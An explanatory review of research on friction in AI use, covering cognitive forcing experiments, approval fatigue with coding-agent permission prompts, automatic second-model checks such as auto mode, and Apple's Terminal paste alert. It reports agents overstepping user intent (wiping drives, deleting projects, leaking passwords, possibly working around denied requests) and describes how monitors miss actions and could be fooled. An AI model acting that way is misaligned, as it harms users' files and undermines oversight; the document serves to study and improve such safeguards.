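| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
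| Followed the AI on both choices, AI wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 percent. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice still did much worse than those working alone, who found the right ingredient on 49 percent of these questions, compared with 27 percent for people with a forcing design and 8 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. On the full task, which also included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, and that drop could be due to chance.

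Forcing made no significant difference to scores across all questions. A rough calculation suggests why. People who saw the suggestion at once found the right ingredient on 56 percent of all questions but on only 8 percent of the quarter where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy on the other three-quarters must have been about:

(56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72 percent

The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67 percent. Both results are approximate because the published figures are adjusted averages. They suggest that people gained accuracy when the AI was wrong and lost some when it was right.

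The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

### Who dislikes it and who benefits

Later papers often overstate this experiment's evidence that people dislike the friction that helps them most. On a five-point scale, forcing did not significantly change people's average wish to use the system frequently (3.62 with forcing, 3.78 without) or their average trust (3.72 with, 3.91 without). People did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64).

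The main evidence that people dislike friction is that those who gave their version of the system lower ratings for liking and trust did better when the AI was wrong. This correlation may mean that effective friction is unpleasant, as Buçinca and colleagues conclude, but it may also arise because sceptical people give lower ratings and catch more errors whatever design they use.

The researchers also measured "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who got both choices right from 2 to 11 percent. Among people low in the trait, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change. The benefits were more similar for the choice of ingredient alone, where accuracy rose from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group.

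People who don't enjoy thinking also benefited, at least on the part of the task that required only a careful look at a photograph. The gap between them and people who do enjoy thinking appeared when participants also had to weigh flavour and carbohydrate. If this pattern holds elsewhere, making people think first may help reluctant thinkers least on harder problems.

### An extra click before the AI's help

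Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried a much lighter step. They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Everyone could press a button to see a language model's answer. About half of the participants sometimes then saw a second button, with a message asking whether they really wanted to see the prediction and comparing the model's usual score in that subject with their own. This second button appeared only in subjects where the person had scored higher than the model, based on a five-question quiz.

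People given the extra step looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues interpret this as reduced overreliance. But they measured how often people asked for help, not how often they followed wrong answers. Some participants looked only out of curiosity or to check an answer they had already worked out.

The group with the extra step also asked for less help in biology, where nobody saw the second button because nobody had scored higher than the model. The message may have led people to think that a model weak in mathematics was also weak in biology, or a flattering comparison in one subject may have made them more confident in general. Both explanations fit the participants' estimates, since people in this group rated the model's accuracy lower in every subject than the other group did and tended to rate their own accuracy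 higher.

This side effect matters because the model's help was most likely to be useful in biology. Friction rightly applied to one subject can therefore discourage people from asking for good help with another.

A five-question quiz is also a crude way to decide who needs friction. Someone who gets 60 percent of such questions right on average will score four or five out of five about a third of the time. The message would then encourage that person to rely on knowledge they don't have. Because the second button always came with the message, the experiment can't separate the effect of an extra click from that of the words.

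### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

The meal experiment used a simulated AI that gave one suggestion per question. In an experiment published in August 2026, Chen and Gero studied friction in open-ended conversation with a language model. The 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power. They wrote one with each of the six designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. After each paragraph they rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Later they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

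All six designs increased workload, writing time and the sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot. Writing a paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. Writing with each friction design also took longer, on average, than writing without AI.

The effects on memory varied. In the table, "yes" means a significant improvement over the ordinary chatbot.

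| Design | Ownership (out of 5) | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.00 | – | – |
| Hold Reveal | 3.00 | Yes | No |
| User Echo | 3.04 | No | No |
| Timer Lockout | 3.21 | Yes | No |
| Less is More | 3.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Think Multiplier | 3.92 | Yes | No |
| Elenchus | 4.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Writing alone | 4.71 | Yes | No |

The recognition test was probably too insensitive to distinguish the designs well. It had one question per paragraph, and even writing alone did not produce a significant improvement.

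The result for User Echo is more interesting because the design resembles the classic advice to answer before seeing the AI's answer. People contributed their own ideas, but the chatbot then returned fairly complete prose they could adopt. Chen and Gero suggest that one contribution at the start may not keep people involved once they receive the finished text. Elenchus never supplied finished text, and Less is More supplied it one sentence at a time, so people had to put the paragraph together themselves.

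The experiment measured people's involvement in writing but not their resistance to wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors and chose topics that required no factual research. A person could remember a paragraph well and feel that it was their own even if it repeated a chatbot's mistake.

### Questions about a plan

AI agents often show a plan before they start work, partly so the user can catch a misunderstanding. But people may approve the plan as uncritically as they accept any other answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would make users look at it more closely.

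In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Participants first judged how ready the work was. One group then went straight to a final judgement and written feedback, while the others had to answer questions first:

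- **Assumptions:** people chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What if:** people picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** people answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

People who answered the assumptions questions were the least likely to accept flawed work, and those who answered only the what-if questions were the most likely. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance. The assumptions group did not differ significantly from people who answered no questions, so the abstract's claim that these questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong.

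A second analysis used a statistical model to account for differences between people and between tasks. In this model, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the group with no questions. The model ranks the four groups in the reverse of their order in the raw results. It also estimates that people were more accurate on the flawed drafts, whereas the raw results show they were less accurate.

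Such complete reversals suggest that the model may have predicted inaccurate feedback and that the paper labels its results backwards. If so, the assumptions questions probably did help. But unless Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the experiment doesn't establish that either set of questions is better than none.

The interviews that accompanied the experiment reveal more about how such questions might work. In them, twelve other people tried both sets of questions while thinking aloud. Some had gone straight to the draft and barely looked at the plan. To answer the questions, they had to read steps they had skipped, and many also went back to the source material. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. The assumptions questions led this person to notice that the AI had assumed access to information the task did not provide.

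In the main experiment, people who answered both sets of questions rated them as significantly more helpful than people who answered one set did, but they did not rely on flawed work significantly less.

### Where friction has added little

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a more serious task, in which Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric violence risk. None of the designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and the failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

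One possible reason is that bias is hard to see in a single case. Someone looking at a photograph of a meal can see an ingredient that the AI missed, but a biased recommendation about one patient may look reasonable. The bias may become visible only when someone compares many patients, so thinking longer about each case would not necessarily reveal it.

Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on a related subject, although the two studies differ too much to compare directly. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical or police help in mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim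 men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flags added no delay or extra screen, but people had to make the decision themselves because there was no recommendation to accept.

A partial explanation can reduce over-reliance on AI less than a full one. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correct spelling and grammar. An AI suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation was meant to make people work out the rest. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, it reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more. On tasks like these, where a full explanation makes errors easy to spot, withholding part of it may remove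 the best way to check the AI's answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested adding friction to warnings. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. A separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation. When it detected one of these tactics, it gave some participants a warning, and gave others the same warning and asked them for a written response.

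| | Followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning and written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made people follow the advice significantly less often than those who had no help. Two other groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and neither showed a significant reduction. Each group had only 30 people, and the two warning groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the written response may have made the warning less effective, made no difference, or helped a little. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply could use up attention that people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

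*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions may make automation bias worse.

### When the effort goes into judging the advice

Friction can help by changing how much effort it takes to check an answer compared with accepting it, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions. Suppose that accepting an answer takes one second and checking it takes 40, a difference of 39 seconds. If everyone has to wait 30 seconds, a person who uses the wait to check needs only about ten seconds more than someone who just accepts the answer.

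Delaying advice works only if people have something useful to examine while they wait. In the meal experiment, they could study the photograph. A laptop owner waiting for an assistant to reveal a terminal command has nothing similar to study and may check their phone instead. A delay after the command appears would help only an owner who can understand it.

The required action also has to involve the advice or the problem. People can hold down four keys without thinking about whether an answer is true, and one of Chen and Gero's participants could not scroll through the text while doing it. Another described being occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when a reply disappeared. The questions about assumptions in an AI's plan were more promising in this respect, because people had to read the plan to answer them.

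People also look for ways to meet a requirement without doing the work. Think Multiplier was supposed to make users explain what they wanted, but one participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. The design's check for repetition did not stop them. They did this partly because the effort seemed too much for the reward. One participant called having to supply 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off".

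Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout sometimes led people to ask for shorter answers or to stop using the chatbot's text. "I just wrote it myself," one person said of Timer Lockout. That is a good result if the aim is to reduce unnecessary use of AI, but it doesn't help someone who needs the answer and can't produce it alone.

The same step can help or obstruct people depending on what they have already done. Elenchus helped people who had not yet decided what to argue, because its questions gave them directions to explore. One participant already had an argument and wanted evidence for it, so further questions only annoyed them. Many participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between questions and direct answers. Chen and Gero recommend exploring friction that users can turn on and off, and point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in 2025, as a sign that some people want it. However, the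 people who choose such a mode may be those who already enjoy thinking things through and so need it least.

Finally, the step has to ask for something the person can supply. Few laptop owners who need an assistant's help could write the terminal command themselves, but they know which folders hold family photographs and which files are safe to lose. Before giving a command, an assistant could ask which folder the owner wants to clear, and then show the folder that the command would affect. The owner could compare the two names without understanding the rest of the command. This would catch a command aimed at the wrong folder, but not one that secretly downloads malware. None of these experiments tested this check.

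## Why people stop reading an agent's permission prompts

A person who takes an assistant's advice still has to carry it out. The laptop owner copies the command, opens the terminal, pastes the line and presses Enter, and could have second thoughts at any of these steps. An agent writes and runs the command itself. The software around it may pause before the command runs and show a permission prompt, where the owner only has to choose "allow" or "deny" for that one action.

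A permission prompt is strong friction for a single action, because nothing happens until the user answers. But agents take many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file change and terminal command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) states that one request to reorganise part of a program can set off dozens of prompts. Many people develop approval fatigue and end up approving prompts by reflex.

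### One prompt to install a package

Suppose the laptop owner asks an agent to find out what is filling the disk. The agent asks to install a small free tool to help. The prompt shows the installation command, including the package's name, and usually offers three choices: allow it, allow it and stop asking about similar commands, or deny it. The name sounds right and the request fits the job, so the owner allows it.

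The prompt doesn't show who published the package, whether the agent looked up the name or invented it, or which other packages will be installed with it. It also doesn't show that a package can run its own script during installation, which files that script will read, where it might send them, or whether the owner could undo any of it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. An agent asks to build a project, which is a routine request, but one of the packages the project depends on is malicious. During the build, the package's script reads the user's key for logging in to other computers and changes the settings that the terminal loads when it opens. The prompt shows only an ordinary build command, and afterwards neither the user nor the agent knows what happened.

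Even someone who reads a permission prompt carefully cannot always tell whether the command is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same short command to clear out old build files and recompile the program. In one project, the command deletes files that the computer can easily recreate. In the other, it deletes the source code and its entire history. The difference is in a separate file that the command reads, so a person who sees only the prompt cannot tell the two apart.

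Some commands are hard to judge even when shown in full. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The agent had written a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The user could allow the script and choose never to be asked again about the command that edits files. Choosing that option to change one word would have let many later edits go ahead without a prompt.

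### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The 97 percent figure is weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself. Most requests are harmless, and if one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who blocked only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, but people may reject a plan because they would like the work done differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65 percent chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent chose a risky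 or destructive command. A plan in ordinary language lets people judge whether the agent has understood them, which they mostly can't do from a single command.

The figures on settings are better evidence that people want the prompts to go away:

- As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some terminal commands run without a prompt.
- 62 percent had either clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks.
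- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in that bypass mode.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any terminal command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, though it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Allowing any Python program is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, since an agent can do almost anything by writing a short program. In OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a "sizable minority" of the company's own staff allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

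The 97 percent approval rate also excludes people who have switched off their prompts, because it covers only the requests that users still see.

### One dangerous command among many

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in the researchers' test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded the tester's decision.

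Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
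| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5 percent. Stopping every command that either the testers or the check objected to would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent. At least in this setting, having a person read every prompt added almost nothing to the check.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomly assigned testers to see the command early or late. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Even the early figure is very low, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers missed the command. They may already have had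 a habit of approving prompts without reading them, or never have had a reason to care.

The testers had less reason to care than most users do. The files weren't theirs, they would have lost nothing if a project had been destroyed, and they were being paid to finish the coding work. They might also have sensibly clicked "allow" because they assumed a test environment was safe to damage. Anthropic chose the commands and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The test included more than 1,000 people, so the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two points either way. It is unclear how far that figure applies to people working on something they value.

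The comparison also doesn't measure how often a check blocks harmless actions, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's August post doesn't give this rate for auto mode, either in the experiment or in ordinary use. An earlier Anthropic post from the same year, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. The check also missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. If the current version is similar, its high score does not come from blocking indiscriminately.

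People can do far better than 13.6 percent in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6 percent of the time. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, had grounds to refuse more than a third of them, and had no other work to do. But the two percentages measure different things, because going beyond the task is not always harmful. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate.

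### How developers decide

Independent studies of developers help explain why people stop reading permission prompts, though they rely mostly on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose more than one description of how they handle a prompt.

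| Handling of permission prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Fewer than half of respondents report reading prompts carefully, and even that is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One in three said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another complained that reading them all defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee had three hours to deliver a piece of work and said they didn't read anything.

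Developers give more attention to requests that look riskier. In the survey, 76.6 percent look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. 61.7 percent would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56.1 percent would never give it full administrator rights. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of prompts, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine, as the installation of a malicious package does. One interviewee, asked what deserved more attention, named this kind of installation.

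Users also can't always tell whether denying a request worked. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or bypassed the refusals. People who learn that denying a request may only make the agent try another approach have less reason to think hard before denying one.

Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and online communities, so their sample may over-represent people with strong views on agents. But other surveys had similar results. In the one by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote, the figure was still 61 percent. They seem to think the finished code is what needs checking, even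 though an agent can leak a password while writing good code. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports on a much smaller sample of 16 agent users. Only three reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people much more careful. Among developers in the larger survey who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. Hearing of these problems probably didn't make anyone careless, but the result casts doubt on the idea that users would read prompts if they understood the risk.

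Some permission systems learn from past answers and stop prompting users about actions they have repeatedly allowed. Salerno and colleagues conclude from the interviews that if users allowed those actions because they were tired or facing a deadline, the system will wrongly treat those approvals as preferences and permanently allow the actions without prompting.

### When the damage is real

Zhong and colleagues looked at what happens after people stop checking. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents mishandling files. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. Confirmed harm appeared in 158 of the 290 reports, and the rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that could lead to harm. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten source code with placeholders and leaked passwords. Among the reports that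 made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss.

The researchers traced each report to one or more causes. The model itself contributed to 168, for example by pursuing the wrong goal, and failures in the software that runs the agent contributed to 218. The user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information for a sound decision. (Six reports involved both.)

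These counts fit the surveys, but they can't show how often agents cause damage. They also can't show how much damage prompts prevent, because nobody files a report when a prompt works. Some of the 80 would probably have happened anyway, since a user who had turned approval off might have clicked "allow" if the prompt had appeared.

The reports show that annoying safeguards can lead people to remove useful ones. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, a restricted area cut off from the rest of the computer. When a legitimate command fails there, the agent asks to run it again outside, and repeated requests lead people to turn the sandbox off altogether. One user of the coding program Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

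### Letting a second model decide

If people approve nearly everything, one answer is to stop asking them. OpenAI released Auto-review, a version of this for Codex, in April 2026. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

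In auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, as do edits inside the project's folder. A second model checks the rest, including most terminal commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

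OpenAI's system lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and reviews only requests to go beyond it. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues based on use inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

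The automatic reviewer therefore approves about 99 percent of requests, even more than the 97 percent that Claude Code's users approve. Its usefulness depends on which requests it refuses, and in OpenAI's tests it denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for.

An automatic check can also remain useful despite false alarms that would make a warning meant for people ineffective. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, a check with Anthropic's earlier error rates would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones. Roughly five blocks in six would be false alarms, and a person who received them would soon learn to dismiss them. With auto mode, the agent responds to most of them by trying something else, so the user loses some time and perhaps gets a clumsier solution.

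### Is a tired person better than none?

Supporters of automatic checks compare them with how people actually respond to approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these prompts make users less safe, because frustrated users turn off all protection, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence for this view. Even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

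Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people choose their own mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in one mode than in the other.

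Wang, Li and Tian accept that current prompts turn people into "OK-button machines", but argue that a model can't approve actions in the person's place, because only the person knows what they want. The instruction "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may look in a folder of private documents, and a more capable model can't recover a preference the user never expressed. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks its actions. And because users can't see these checks happening, they can't tell how far to trust them or why something legitimate was blocked.

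The first of these arguments matches what Anthropic found when it examined its own check's failures. In most of the misses, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up" some work, and the check treated that as permission to overwrite the work's history. A prompt would at least have put the question to the user, who knew the answer, though the user might not have read it.

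Later developments have weakened another of Wang and colleagues' arguments. In April 2026, they found that none of 21 commercial systems relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intentions, and they took this as a sign that companies had learned not to do it. Within months, two of the largest companies were doing it, one of them by default.

A second model doesn't necessarily have more information than the person did, either. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly destroyed files. With six existing safety systems, including auto mode, between 35 and 94 percent of these tasks ended in harm. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models, so its usual version might do better or worse. For the laptop owner's disk tool, the check could judge whether installing something fits the request, but it would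 have little more information than the owner about what is inside the package. By default, auto mode also exempts packages that a project already lists, which would include any that became malicious after the developer added them.

It isn't clear how much understanding people lose when the prompts disappear, because a developer who clicks "allow" without reading them doesn't learn much about the agent either. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed found individual prompts easy to follow, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that revealed little about its decisions.

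The more familiar risk is that people trust the check too much. People who rely on auto mode may assume that an action is safe because nothing stopped it, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulator often missed events that their automated aid failed to announce. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence, from Yan's study, is that feeling in control is a poor guide to how much people block. Participants felt about equally in control whether they approved every action, had a model screen the requests first, or set rules in advance, but those who set rules blocked clearly less. Those who set rules had chosen "ask me" for 81 percent of them, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

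In the same study, having a model handle the easy decisions so that people had more attention for the hard ones did not appear to help. The group whose requests were screened by a model saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9 percent of these seven, slightly less than the 59.6 percent for people who saw every prompt. Sessions of about 11 minutes are probably too short for fatigue to set in, so screening might still help over weeks of use.

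An automatic check is very likely an improvement for someone who already approves everything. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads and understands each request, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. None of these studies compared the check with careful reviewers working on their own projects, so it isn't known how good a reviewer has to be to do better than the check.

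### Users who can't read the commands

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who work with software, but agents now reach other people too. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Other products differ widely. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT in the early summer, its ordinary chat required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, with no way to approve actions in advance. They found no way to set browser permissions in its agent mode, which operates a web browser for the user.

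A prompt that shows a terminal command helps the laptop owner even less than it helps a developer, so the owner loses less when a model decides instead. But the model's mistakes can do the owner more harm. Claude Code's check skips edits inside the project folder partly because developers keep a history of their code and can review what changed. A folder of family photographs usually has no such history, so a deleted picture may be lost permanently unless the owner has a backup.

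## Checks placed at the moment of a risky action

People stop reading permission prompts partly because nearly all of them concern harmless actions. A check that appears only at a risky moment should hold their attention better, as long as the software can recognise that moment. An alert that Apple added to the Mac in 2026 is meant to do this for pasted commands. Researchers have also tried changing what people see when they approve an agent's action and how much a single approval covers.

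### Apple's alert for pasted commands

macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, can stop a person from pasting text into Terminal, the terminal program that comes with every Mac. Apple added the alert to counter attacks like the one Huntress investigated, in which a Mac owner copied a harmful command from a page on ChatGPT's site.

The alert's heading is "Possible malware, Paste blocked". MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* reproduces the text below it, which explains that the Mac has not been harmed and that scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal. The alert lists websites, "chat agents", apps, files and phone calls as common sources of such instructions. According to AppleInsider, the buttons are "Don't Paste" and "Paste Anyway".

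Apple's *Terminal and script protections* gives three conditions, and the alert appears only when all of them are met:

- The person hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common programming tools on it.
- The text came from one of a fixed set of apps, including popular web browsers, Mail and messaging apps.

The alert also stays off for 24 hours after someone first sets up a Mac. It does not depend on the content of the pasted text. In *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), a collection of analyses, Adam Codega reports that even "hello world" can trigger the alert, and counts 74 apps on the list of sources.

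Apple did not explain any of this until June, as Chawake reported in *Apple finally explains why your Mac has been blocking Terminal commands* (2026). Others guessed, sometimes wrongly. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* describes the alert as a feature that scans commands, which is a natural reading of "Possible malware". Someone who mistakenly believes that the alert checks every command may think a command is safe when no alert appears.

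### Why the alert ignores the command

Wardle (2026), in *ClickFix*, gives the best argument for warning about malware without looking for any. ClickFix is the security industry's name for attacks that trick people into pasting a harmful command. Patrick Wardle, of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, added a similar check to BlockBlock, a free security tool for the Mac, about a month before Apple released its own. BlockBlock's alert can appear after any paste into a terminal program. Wardle argues that experienced users are unlikely to fall for these attacks, while people who rarely use a terminal also rarely paste anything harmless into one, so they would see few false alarms.

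In an invented example, a programmer pastes 20 commands a day, a laptop owner pastes six a year, and each encounters one malicious command in five years. If an alert appeared at every paste, the programmer would see about 36,500 alerts over that time and the laptop owner would see 30. Any given alert would therefore be about 1,200 times more likely to be right for the laptop owner.

Attackers can also disguise a command more easily than they can hide where it came from. In the Huntress case, part of the command was scrambled. A check that searched for suspicious words would need updating for each new disguise, but a check for text copied from a browser would not depend on how the command was written.

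Wardle also explains that the check has to come before the paste because a terminal processes pasted text line by line and carries out some commands itself, without starting another program that a security tool could notice. By the time something visibly suspicious starts, part of the command may already have run.

Apple's alert misses everyone who doesn't fit the profile. For *Saving us from ourselves?* (2026), the blogger Dr. Drang created a file containing an instruction to delete a test folder and put it on a web server. Dr. Drang then copied a command from Safari that downloaded the file and ran it, and the folder was deleted without a warning. The alert wasn't meant for regular Terminal users like Dr. Drang, but a laptop owner who had opened Terminal two weeks earlier wouldn't have seen it either. Anyone who follows an assistant's harmless terminal advice every few weeks will unknowingly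 keep the alert switched off.

The alert may also appear only once. In *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection*, Ferdous Saljooki's instructions for triggering it on a test Mac include deleting a stored record that the user has acknowledged the warning. This suggests that a person who clicks "Paste Anyway" won't see it again, though Apple's pages don't mention such a limit. If so, the laptop owner in the example could easily see the alert for a harmless command and not for the malicious one. Only one of the owner's 30 pastes is malicious, so the chance that it comes first is one in 30.

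People who do see the alert still have to decide whether to paste the command. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* advises them not to paste it unless they are certain what it does and where it came from, and adds that they can click "Paste Anyway" if they are certain the source is trusted. Many people can judge only the source, and over-trust makes them judge it badly. The owner in the Huntress case might have felt certain, because the page really was on ChatGPT's site. The mention of chat agents might have made the owner hesitate, but the alert offers no other way to free disk space.

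A warning about scammers is also a poor warning about honest mistakes. Someone who got a command directly from an assistant may reasonably decide that the warning doesn't apply, even if the command would delete the wrong folder.

One MacRumors reader complained that the alert doesn't show the text about to be pasted. BlockBlock does show it, which helps people who can read commands and perhaps those who notice that the text is scrambled.

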